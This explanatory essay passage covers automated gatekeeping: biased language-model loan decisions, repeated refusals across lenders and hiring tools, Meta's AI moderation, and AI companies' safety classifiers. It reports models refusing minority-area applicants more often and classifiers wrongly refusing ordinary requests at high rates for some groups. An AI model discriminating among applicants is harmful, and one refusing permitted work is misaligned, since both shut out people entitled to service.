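Some lenders have started to use language models, the technology behind chatbots, in underwriting. These models process an application as text, including details that a credit model would never receive as input.

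Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small, freely available models 8,373 real mortgage applications. Each model judged every application twice, with the same finances but a different neighbourhood. One neighbourhood had many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and the other was mostly White, but both were in the same city area and had similar incomes. Three of the four models refused the minority-area version more often. In the most extreme case, Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applications placed in Hispanic areas of New York State and 34.0% of the same applications placed in White areas. Mistral's model showed almost no difference.

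Telling the models not to discriminate didn't reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. When a model refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the version from a minority area, so that applicant would seem to have more to fix before reapplying. The instructions also widened the gap in how often models gave "Other" as a reason, which doesn't explain the refusal.

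The experiment shows bias more clearly than wrongful refusals. Real lenders had already turned down all of these applications, so many of the applicants may have been poor risks. The prompt also stated the share of minority residents in the neighbourhood, which a careful lender would leave out.

Subtler cues, such as grammar and names, can matter too. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model approved a $3,064 loan to a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 when the application was in flawless English. When the application had frequent grammatical errors but the same finances, the model refused the loan and cited the credit score. *MortarBench* (2026) tested AI agents that process mortgage applications by adding transfers to bank statements and changing only the sender's name. Seven models labelled transfers from people with English names as foreign 15.7% of the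 time. For invented companies with names in other languages, the rate was on average about 65 percentage points higher. An applicant could therefore have to prove that money from a cousin who lives nearby didn't come from abroad.

The bias can hurt groups one might not expect. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which a model rates an application for a $10,000 loan. The applicant's age, race, sex, citizenship and education change, while the income, debts, savings and credit score stay the same. The title is the paper's main finding. A lender that tested only for bias against Black applicants or women would miss a bias against white men without degrees.

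### What a refusal costs, and why it can last

People with low scores still need money, and often pay more for it. Bakker and colleagues report that groups with lower scores apply for credit more often, owe less, are less able to cover an unexpected expense, and rely more on payday loans and pawn shops. Suppose a refused applicant borrows $500 from a payday lender that charges $15 per $100 every two weeks, and takes three months to pay it back. The fees come to about $450, compared with about $25 in interest on a bank loan at 20% a year.

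These surveys can't separate the effects of being refused from the effects of already being poor. The study of Fannie Mae's software comes closer because it compares similar people on either side of the 50% limit. It estimates that the limit prevents $7.7 billion of ordinary mortgage lending a year and pushes 40,000 households into more expensive loans. That is about $190,000 per household, so each additional percentage point of interest would cost a family about $1,900 in the first year.

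A small firm that is refused a loan often loses an opportunity to someone else. Suppose a 26-year-old caterer wants to borrow $15,000 for a van that would bring in $1,000 a month. If a lender refuses her and she saves for a year instead, she loses $12,000 of income and avoids perhaps $1,500 in interest. Young owners like her are more likely to be refused. According to *Underwriting Based on Cash Flow Helps Younger Entrepreneurs Access Credit* (2025), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, each extra year of age up to 40 raises an owner's chance of approval by 0.29 percentage points, so the caterer's chance is about 4 points lower than a 40-year-old's. As the title indicates, lenders can reduce this disadvantage by looking at the money moving through a firm's bank account.

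A refusal also keeps the applicant's file thin. Without an account, the caterer can't build a record of payments, so her next lender sees the same short history. If she applies to several other lenders, her score may fall, because new applications are treated as a warning sign. The law review article *Presumption of Creditworthiness* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since people need fair credit to build the fair score that would get them fair credit. It proposes that lenders presume people without a history to be creditworthy. Blattner and Nelson call the problem "credit score hysteresis", meaning that unequal access to credit leads to unequal files later.

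Most people without a credit score do eventually get one. The share of American adults with a score rose from 81.6% to 87.5% between 2010 and 2020. Low scores last longer than missing ones. Bakker and colleagues sorted people aged 23 to 30 into five groups by their 2008 scores, and by 2020 the gap between the second and fourth groups had shrunk only from 134 points to 122. Missed payments explain most of the differences in scores, so thin files probably contribute less to this persistence than early debts do.

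Lenders could learn which of the people they normally refuse would repay by lending to some of them. Blattner suggested this in an interview with Stanford's business school and said that some online lenders already do it. If a lender makes 100 such loans of $500 at 15% interest and 25 default, it loses $12,500 on those and earns $5,625 in interest on the rest, a net loss of about $69 per borrower. But the lender then reports the 75 good borrowers to the credit bureaus, and its rivals can offer them cheaper loans without having taken that loss, so each lender has a reason to wait for another to go first.

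### What automated lending has improved

Automated underwriting has also brought credit to people who couldn't get it before. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, studied American mortgage lenders' switch to such systems in the 1990s. The new systems used more complex statistical rules, and households could borrow more. The switch also raised house prices, so some of the gain went to home sellers.

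Later changes to the software widened access further. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, examined a major underwriting system that had restricted some applicants because the data about them had become less reliable. When the system dropped the restrictions, more people got mortgages and risk did not rise noticeably. Some of the people it had shut out must therefore have been good borrowers.

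Automation can also reduce discrimination, because a loan officer who dislikes an applicant has less influence over the result. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) summarises a 2022 study of mortgage prices by Bartlett and colleagues. Algorithmic online lenders in the study charged Black and Latino borrowers more than other borrowers for comparable loans, but by a smaller margin than traditional lenders did. Upstart, which sells AI lending software, says in its *2025 Access to Credit Report* that its model would approve 41% more applicants than a traditional one, and 52% more Black applicants, at interest rates about a third lower. Upstart profits if lenders believe this, and it built the traditional model in the comparison, which has only seven inputs.

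More lending isn't always good for the borrower, however. In the worked example with the lenient cutoff, the lender accepted 54% of the bad applicants with short files and only 24% of those with long ones. A borrower who defaults can end up worse off than an applicant who was refused, with a debt, collection calls and a serious default on file instead of a thin record. Lenders can also misjudge whole populations at once. Albanesi and Vamossy cite research showing that mortgage defaults rose sharply even among people with high scores during the 2007–2009 housing crisis.

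Lowering the cutoff helps borrowers who would repay, but it harms those who take on debts they can't repay. Better information can help both groups. Blattner and Nelson's small figure for low-income applicants, a gain of 0.8 points in approvals, therefore understates the benefit, because more of the loans would go to people who could repay them and fewer to people who would have defaulted.

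## Why do refusals pile up on the same people?

A caterer turned down by one lender can apply to another, but this helps less if the second lender makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same score and cutoff, they refuse the same people, and 1 good applicant in 10 can't borrow from any of them.

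Lenders can also make the same mistakes without sharing software. Suppose 10% of the good applicants have thin credit files, and each lender, using its own model, wrongly refuses 64% of them and 4% of everyone else. Each lender still refuses 10% overall, but about 1 good applicant in 93 is now refused by all five.

| | Wrongful refusals in total | People refused at least once | People refused by all five |
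| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated mistakes | 50,000 | about 41,000 | 1 |
| Separate models that all struggle with thin files | 50,000 | about 26,600 | about 1,070 |
| One shared score | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Even a lender that measured its own mistakes perfectly would find the same 10% in every row. The difference would matter a lot to applicants, because a first loan is usually worth much more to them than a second offer. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three companies and ten excellent candidates. If all three companies wrongly reject the same two people, those two get no offer, but if each company rejects a different two, all ten get at least one.

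Researchers call widespread reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Most American lenders use scores from one of two companies, and many mail servers rely on Spamhaus's blocklists. By May 2023, over 60% of the hundred largest American companies were using hiring software from one firm, HireVue.

### Do real systems fail the same people?

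Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon between 2020 and 2022. The systems recognised emotions in faces, understood spoken commands or judged whether a text was positive. For each of eleven datasets, they compared three systems and counted how often all three were wrong about the same item. The "if unrelated" column in the table is the product of the three error rates.

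| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if unrelated | All three wrong, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facial emotions (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 14%, 22%, 48% | 1.4% | 4.3% |

Shared failures were more common than chance predicts on all eleven datasets. Improving individual systems didn't reduce them much. When one system improved, only 10% of its gains came on items that the other two got wrong, although those items made up 27% of the mistakes it could have fixed. In one year, Amazon's text system corrected 78 shared failures and created 78 new ones.

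Some items may simply be hard. All three systems failed more often on faces whose emotions human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed on some that the labellers found easy. Human experts also repeat each other's mistakes. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists were right and wrong about the same patients more consistently than two AI models were. The models' shared failures exceeded chance by the most for patients with the darkest skin, while the dermatologists' pattern didn't vary significantly with skin colour.

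*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that, unlike those, decided whether to accept a person. It covers 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a hiring-software company. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks, and a model for each job compares their play with that of current employees. pymetrics reuses a person's results for any job they apply for within 330 days. Its models recommended against 42% of applications on average, and employers usually reject those without a person considering them.

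Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. If the ten decisions were unrelated, only about 1 person in 1,000 would be rejected for all ten, even if every job rejected half its applicants. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten jobs, so the 4% is about 20 people, but rejections clustered on the same people at every number of applications.

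The researchers also asked pymetrics to score 939 of the applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But an applicant choosing among jobs that similar people had applied for would have to apply to 25 of them to bring the risk of rejection from every one below 0.1%. If the decisions were unrelated, ten would be enough.

The repeated rejections that Bommasani and colleagues found weren't necessarily wrongful, because they had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and a weak applicant should expect repeated rejections. They compared their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The invented applicants were about equally appealing, and their rejections clustered no more than chance predicts. Real applicants differ in ability, so some clustering would appear even if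 every employer judged them separately and accurately.

The study also found that rejections could cluster by race in ways the overall figures did not show. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a gap too small to trigger scrutiny under a US guideline that compares groups' selection rates. When the researchers checked each job separately, 10.6% of jobs fell short of that guideline for Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants had applied for at least one of those jobs.

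Language models also tend to agree with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each chose a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. The figure would have been 0.3% if the firms had selected applicants independently, and 75% if all 20 had used the same ranking. The simulation ignored who was suited to the job, so it measures agreement between models rather than their mistakes.

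### When does repeated refusal become a wrong?

Philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of both the Toups and Bommasani studies, and law professor Deborah Hellman made an influential moral argument about repeated refusal in 2022. They call a decision arbitrary if it fails to serve the decision-maker's own aims, as when a lender refuses people over a trait that has nothing to do with repayment. A lender's rule is arbitrary only if the evidence shows that another available rule would serve the lender better. Misjudging one person isn't enough, since every rule misjudges somebody.

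Creel and Hellman argue that one lender's arbitrary refusal doesn't in itself wrong the applicant. A lender wrongs her if it refuses her because of her race, and may wrong her if it breaks a promise about how it will decide. But it has no duty to her to pursue its own profits efficiently.

A refusal becomes a moral problem when it is repeated across a sector, because it then shuts a person out of many important opportunities. An exclusion that severe needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't have one. A rule that works is justified by helping the lender, but Creel and Hellman think even this may not be enough if the exclusion is severe. So they object to the repetition, whether or not the rule is arbitrary.

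One proposed remedy is for gatekeepers to choose at random among models that perform about equally well. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one wrongly refuses Ana and the other wrongly refuses Ben. Five lenders that all use the first model will all refuse Ana, but if each tosses a coin to choose a model, the chance that all five refuse her falls to 1 in 32.

The argument leaves unclear who commits the wrong. If one lender may refuse Ana, it's hard to see why four other lenders' decisions would make its refusal wrong. Toups and colleagues point out that a gatekeeper often can't see the others' decisions, isn't responsible for the combined result and has no incentive to fix it alone. That makes the problem easier to assign to a regulator or the company that sells the shared score.

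### Does sharing an algorithm exclude more people?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that sharing an algorithm needn't leave more people without jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out however employers choose. When employers rank candidates separately, someone whom all 90 rank second could get nothing, because each employer might have a different favourite. Under a shared ranking, that person would get the second job. Hedden and Raghavan add that it may be easier to find and remove bias in one algorithm than in many.

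They concede that separate systems let more people through if every gatekeeper accepts anyone above a fixed cutoff, as in the five-lender example, but say this assumes that more jobs or loans are available. That is a strong reply for hiring, and they think it also applies roughly to lending, because lenders have limited money. But a lender that isn't short of funds could profitably make more loans if more good applicants cleared its cutoff. The reply doesn't work for email. A mailbox provider doesn't have to block one newsletter to make room for another, so a shared mistake on a blocklist can shut out a sender without letting anyone else in.

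Sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse for the gatekeepers themselves, even when it is more accurate than their own judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Suppose there are three applicants, one of them excellent. Each firm's own recruiters rank her first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. An algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% of the time and third 15% of the time.

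If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the applicant whenever the algorithm ranks her in its top two, which happens 85% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first firm to choose hires her 60% of the time. When it misses her, the other firm's recruiters assess her independently and hire her 70% of the time, for a total of 88%. Yet each firm does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both switch, and each firm's chance of hiring her falls from 44% to 42.5%.

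Raghavan, who helped write that proof, and Hedden now argue that the loss is usually modest and avoidable. Even without a shared algorithm, employers' mistakes aren't fully independent, because recruiters share prejudices, such as those about accents. A firm that finds better information can also profit by leaving the shared system. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, one algorithm that averaged every firm's estimates chose better people than the firms did separately. Building it could be expensive, though, because someone would have to collect all the information that the firms gather separately. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much value a hiring market can lose this way and concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem grave.

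These results don't settle the moral question, because "welfare" in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model means the value firms get from the people they hire. It excludes what rejected applicants lose, so welfare could be high even if the same people were rejected every year.

Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by another objection, that a shared system may learn less. A lender can get stuck refusing a type of good borrower, as described earlier. If five lenders share records, one unlucky sample can be enough to make them all refuse that type, whereas if they keep separate records, all five must be unlucky. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for a simple choice between two options, where separate decision-makers are more likely to generate enough evidence to identify the better one. Deliberately trying uncertain options, as many online platforms do, reduces the problem.

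### One good filter or several poor ones

A shared system can also refuse fewer people because it is more accurate. Suppose five lenders with poor separate methods each wrongly refuse 30% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they switched to a shared score that wrongly refused only 2%, all five would refuse the same 2%.

| Lenders the applicant tries | All refuse, with separate methods | All refuse, with the shared score |
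| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 9% | 2% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2% |

The shared score is better for people who apply to three lenders or fewer, but worse than separate methods for those who can keep trying. Hedden and Raghavan note that people who can submit more applications tend to be wealthier. In the pymetrics records, 84% of people applied for only one job, although many had probably also applied to employers outside the system. Replacing several poor filters with one good one could be a large improvement for someone who can make only one or two attempts, even though a small group would be rejected everywhere.

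A shared system also makes mistakes easier to correct. A sender that Spamhaus removes from its blocklist regains access to every server that relies on the list. If each provider kept its own list, the sender would have to find and persuade them one at a time. But a shared list needs a reliable way to correct mistakes, because a sender that can't get off it has no alternative.

### The cost of clearing the bar

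Even qualified people may have to spend money to pass a gatekeeper's test. Gatekeepers know that applicants try to look better than they are, for example by opening credit accounts they don't need, and may raise the cutoff in response. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the "social burden" of a rule as the average amount that qualified people would have to spend to be accepted. They prove that when a gatekeeper becomes more accurate by raising its cutoff to counter gaming, the social burden also rises.

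Suppose a lender wants borrowers whose true credit score, before any effort to improve it, is at least 60 out of 100. A loan is worth $1,000 to each applicant. Salaried workers can raise their score for $50 a point, while hourly workers pay $125 a point because they lose wages when they take time off to visit a bank. Each group has five qualified people, with true scores of 65, 70, 75, 80 and 85. People pay to reach the cutoff only if it costs no more than the loan is worth, so salaried workers will buy up to 20 points and hourly workers up to eight.

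| Lender's cutoff | Average cost to qualify, salaried | Average cost to qualify, hourly | Qualified people accepted, salaried | Qualified people accepted, hourly | Lowest true score that gets in, salaried | Lowest true score that gets in, hourly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | $0 | $0 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 40 | 52 |
| 70 | $50 | $125 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 50 | 62 |
| 80 | $300 | $750 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60 | 72 |

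At a cutoff of 60, salaried workers with true scores as low as 40 can spend enough to reach it. A cutoff of 80 stops them, but two qualified hourly workers give up because reaching it would cost them more than the loan is worth. The people the lender accepts will repay well, and its refusals won't include those who gave up.

If two groups differ only in that one pays k times as much per point, the gap between their burdens is (k − 1) times the burden of the group that pays less. Here k is 2.5, so the gap grows from zero at a cutoff of 60 to 1.5 × $300, or $450, at a cutoff of 80.

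Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, found that a gatekeeper that must apply one rule to both groups tends to accept some unqualified people from one and refuse some qualified people from the other. At the cutoff of 70, for instance, the lender accepts salaried workers with true scores in the 50s and refuses hourly workers with true scores of 60 or 61. Hu and colleagues also show that paying part of the hourly workers' costs can lead the gatekeeper to change its rule, which in some cases leaves both groups worse off and benefits only the gatekeeper.

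Raising a credit score to a lender's cutoff can cost one group more than another even if each point costs everyone the same. Black borrowers who repay tend to have lower scores than white borrowers who repay, as described earlier, so they need more points to reach any given cutoff. Using 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that raising the cutoff widened the gap in costs. They assumed a price per point rather than measuring one, so the study is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Some of the spending may be useful, because paying off a debt can make the borrower safer as well as improve the score, unlike opening an unnecessary account.

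### Who gives up

Researchers who study government services have examined similar costs for longer. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who work on public administration, call them "administrative burden" and divide them into three kinds:

- **Learning costs** are the effort of finding out what a service offers, whether you qualify and how to apply.
- **Compliance costs** are the time and money spent on forms, documents, travel and waiting.
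- **Psychological costs** include stress, stigma and the feeling of having no control.

People described in earlier sections faced all of these costs. Working out DKIM is a learning cost for a food bank, the 26 hours Jasmine Ault spent trying to appeal were a compliance cost, and having to deny a false accusation of child exploitation is a psychological cost.

The economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied who gives up when applying for disability benefits becomes harder. They looked at closures of American Social Security offices, where staff help people apply. After a closure, applications in the surrounding area fell by about 10%, and the number of people who ended up receiving benefits fell by 16%. The effect was largest for people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

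The number of recipients fell by a larger percentage than the number of applications, so either qualified people gave up more often or those who still applied did worse without help. If the extra effort had mainly discouraged people who didn't qualify, the number of recipients would have fallen by a smaller percentage. The size of the effect may be different at a bank or a social network than at a benefits office, but the finding counts against assuming that people who abandon an appeal or an application had a weak case.

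## What changes when AI models make the decision?

Language models could reduce some of the obstacles that make people give up. They can read a post alongside the comments around it, answer an appeal in seconds, and explain a decision in the user's own language. But they also let a company operate without the staff that excluded users are trying to reach.

### Meta replaces reviewers

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement within a few years. It promised to deploy only systems that had consistently beaten existing methods, and to use fewer outside firms for human review. By June, language models were handling about half of the review requests that had previously gone to people, and Meta wanted to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. The Financial Times reported these figures, which Wallace and heise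 online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) repeat.

In Meta's early tests, one AI system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Another found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.

Some Meta employees gave the Guardian a very different account in November (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and said the AI misses nuance, especially outside English. One said that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anybody who can help. These employees may be biased against the technology because they have watched colleagues lose their jobs to it, but they also see mistakes that outsiders can't.

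The campaign group Repro Uncensored counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. Part of the rise may be because more people know where to report a takedown, and the counts don't separate bans by the new AI from bans by older tools.

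### What does "13% fewer mistakes" mean?

Meta's main reply to its critics is that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. It gave these figures in July and again in November, when it called them averages from its "latest tests". The 13% figure depends on what counts as a mistake, which Meta's statement doesn't define.

Suppose 10,000 posts in a batch break the rules. Human reviewers remove 8,000 of them, along with 1,000 innocent posts. An AI that finds 10% more violations removes 8,800 of the 10,000.

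| | Violating posts removed | Innocent posts removed | Wrongful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reviewers | 8,000 | 1,000 | 11.1% |
| AI, if it removes 13% fewer innocent posts | 8,800 | 870 | 9.0% |
| AI, if its wrongful share is 13% lower | 8,800 | 942 | 9.7% |
| AI, if "mistakes" include missed violations | 8,800 | 1,410 | 13.8% |

In the last row, the human reviewers make 3,000 mistakes, of which 1,000 are wrongful removals and 2,000 are missed violations. The AI makes 2,610 mistakes, of which 1,410 are wrongful removals and 1,200 are missed violations. Its total is 13% lower even though it removes 41% more innocent posts. Meta refers to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which suggests that it counted only wrongful removals, but the wording is not conclusive.

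Even on the most favourable reading, the number of wrongful removals depends on how much Meta enforces. If 1,000 mistakes fall by 13% to 870 and enforcement then grows by 20%, the number of mistakes rises to 1,044. Growth above 15% cancels the improvement, and 7% is enough if the AI handles only half the work, as it did in June. Enforcement may well grow, since AI makes each review cheaper and Meta wants to find more violations.

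Social Media Today pointed out that when Meta reported fewer mistakes in 2025, it was also removing much less content, which would have reduced mistakes anyway.

An AI system can remove more posts than human teams did and still make fewer mistakes, if its error rate is low enough. If the human teams had wrongly removed 100 posts for every 1,000 they rightly removed as sexual solicitation, a system that rightly removed twice as many, and whose share of wrongful removals was 60% lower, would wrongly remove about 75.

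Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Cutting these by 13% would spare about 7 million posts a quarter and leave about 46 million wrongly removed.

An average can also improve while results get worse for one group. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 mistakes affect speakers of widely used languages and 200 affect everyone else. If mistakes fall by a quarter to 600 for the first group and rise by 35% to 270 for the second, the total still falls by 13% to 870.

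### How could anyone check?

Before deploying an AI model, Meta compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). An outside check would need a random sample of posts that both the AI and ordinary reviewers had judged. Independent experts would decide each case without knowing who had made which decision. They would need to report results separately for each language and policy, and for posts and accounts, since a 13% improvement on posts wouldn't show that account bans had improved.

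If human reviewers are wrong in 10% of removals and the AI in 8.7%, an auditor checking separate samples would need about 8,000 removals from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three minutes a case and $40 an hour, that would cost about $32,000 per language, which Meta could easily afford. But some languages may not have 16,000 removals to check, so their speakers would know least about whether the AI works for them.

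In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and their two fellow co-chairs of the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. The Board has since had early, confidential access to the new system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board announced that it would write guidance for the whole industry and asked the public how to test and audit such systems.

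The best public evidence is Meta's own estimate of the share of its removals that are correct. On Instagram, the estimate rose from 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to 92% by mid-2026, but on Facebook it barely moved. The timing suggests language models could have helped, but Meta was changing other things too. Meta does credit language models with reducing the amount of nudity people see on Facebook.

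Meta says that when the people who label its removal samples disagree, a third person decides. But in March it disclosed that it had begun using AI to help estimate how much violating content is on its platforms. If it ever used similar AI to label the removal samples, a mistake shared by the model that removes content and the model that labels it would not show up in the statistics.

The same problem affects appeals, so an AI that makes fewer mistakes at first can still leave more innocent people shut out. Suppose human reviewers wrongly shut out 1,000 people, half of them appeal, and another person corrects 60% of the mistakes appealed. That leaves 700 people shut out. Now suppose an AI wrongly shuts out 870 people and half of them appeal, but a similar AI reviews the appeals and corrects 20% of the mistakes because it tends to misread the same posts. That leaves 783 people shut out.

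Meta has promised to keep people in charge of appeals over lost accounts, but many users aren't convinced. More than 60,000 have signed a petition asking for human review, according to The Next Web.

### The protest group and the AI tool

On 17 October 2026, the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, held events across the United States to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Instagram suspended its account. The account came back after about 90 minutes, but the organisers couldn't post until after 5 p.m., according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

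Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, apologised that evening and said the account had triggered automated systems by posting, sharing or commenting very often. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day, Stone said instead that Meta's security systems had detected a tool built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the earlier volume. He said the requests "resembled automated bot traffic" (Torff, 2026, *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*). Instagram's engineers had traced the problem to the account's "reading" activity, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026).

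Legum suspects political bias. He lists other critics of Trump whose accounts or advertisements Meta restricted by mistake, and describes the company's close ties to the administration. Meta didn't answer when he asked whether the administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings. Meta's change of explanation is a reason for caution, but its second explanation is more specific and fits the coalition's objection to the first. Testing for bias would require comparing how often Meta wrongly suspends equally active accounts on each side.

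Ten days later, a week before the election, Instagram suspended an account that the Senate candidate Angie Nixon used to reach Latino voters. The suspension came during a rally, and the account was back by the next morning. The notice had given Nixon until 25 April 2027 to appeal, according to Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*.

### When honest users look like bots

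Meta's system seems to have correctly detected that software was reading Instagram through the No Kings account, but it wrongly treated this as a sign of abuse. Automated browsing used to be a stronger sign of abuse, because few ordinary people had software that could browse for them. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are changing that.

Suppose 1% of a million accounts are abusive, 80% of the abusive ones use automated tools, and the platform suspends every account that does. As more honest people start using agents, the system gets worse without anyone changing it:

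| Honest users with automated tools | Abusers suspended | Honest users suspended | Wrongful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 8,000 | 4,950 | 38% |
| 2% | 8,000 | 19,800 | 71% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 99,000 | 93% |

Small organisations may be more likely to be wrongly suspended for using AI agents. A large company can pay a marketing firm or buy official access to a platform's data, while a group of volunteers might ask an AI agent to read hundreds of comments the night before an event. However, I know of no count of suspended agent users by size of organisation.

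People with disabilities have faced a similar problem for longer. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, explains in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* that puzzles meant to keep out bots also keep out people who can't see or hear them. An AI agent could help a blind person use a badly designed website, but a filter that blocks all automated visitors would block that person too.

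Some of these suspensions are valid under the platform's own rules, since many platforms forbid automated data collection without permission. Meta called the No Kings suspension an error, but its statement doesn't make clear whether other users may connect similar tools, so users who want to follow the rules have to guess.

A platform could also slow down a burst of requests or ask the account holder to confirm them, instead of allowing the burst or suspending the account. Either step would stop a scraper about as well as a suspension, at least for a few hours, and an honest group could keep posting in the meantime.

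### Who gets to use the strongest models?

AI companies are gatekeepers too. They ban accounts that appear to break their rules, run classifiers that block dangerous requests, and give some customers more access than others. In July 2026, the Oversight Board said that leading AI models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*).

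*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a classifier Anthropic tested as a safeguard against requests for help with weapons raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000. If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, 0.05% is roughly the false positive rate.

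The refusal rate for some groups can be far above that average. Suppose 1,000 of every million harmless requests come from people studying infectious diseases, and the classifier wrongly refuses 500 of the million. If 400 of those come from the disease researchers, it refuses 40% of their requests and 0.01% of everyone else's. A student who is refused can rephrase the question or look up the answer, but a researcher who depends on the model for the same kind of work every day may have to stop using it.

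Tiered access is meant to solve this problem. In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This lets Anthropic judge a request partly by who is making it, so it should wrongly refuse approved organisations less often.

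Approval may be harder to get for people without an institution behind them. A hospital's security team can point to a contract, a website and a legal department. A volunteer who maintains free software that thousands of companies rely on may have an equally good reason to look for flaws in it but less evidence to offer, much like a borrower with a thin credit file.

The company also has less to gain from vetting small applicants carefully. If vetting takes five hours at $60 an hour, the $300 cost is small compared with the revenue from a customer who spends $500,000 a year, but more than the company would earn from one who spends $240.

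Strict vetting can still be right. If one misuse would do 1,000 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal, then under the earlier formula the company should refuse anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of misusing the model. Few strangers can show that their risk is that low. The harm from this caution then falls mostly on honest people who lack credentials, even if the company has weighed everyone's losses correctly.

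I know of no public figures on how many applicants AI companies approve for restricted models, or on approval rates by type of applicant. So we can't say whether independent researchers and small organisations are wrongly refused more often. Even those figures would miss people who read the requirements and decided not to apply.

Bans matter more as people build their work around AI. Users can appeal a ban by Anthropic or OpenAI online, but the same company decides the appeal. A two-person firm whose product runs on one model would be in much the same position as the designer who sells through Instagram. It could switch to a competitor's model more easily than she could move her followers, unless the competitor refused it for the same reason.

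### Accused of using AI

Some schools and publishers use detectors to estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating against someone who did the work.

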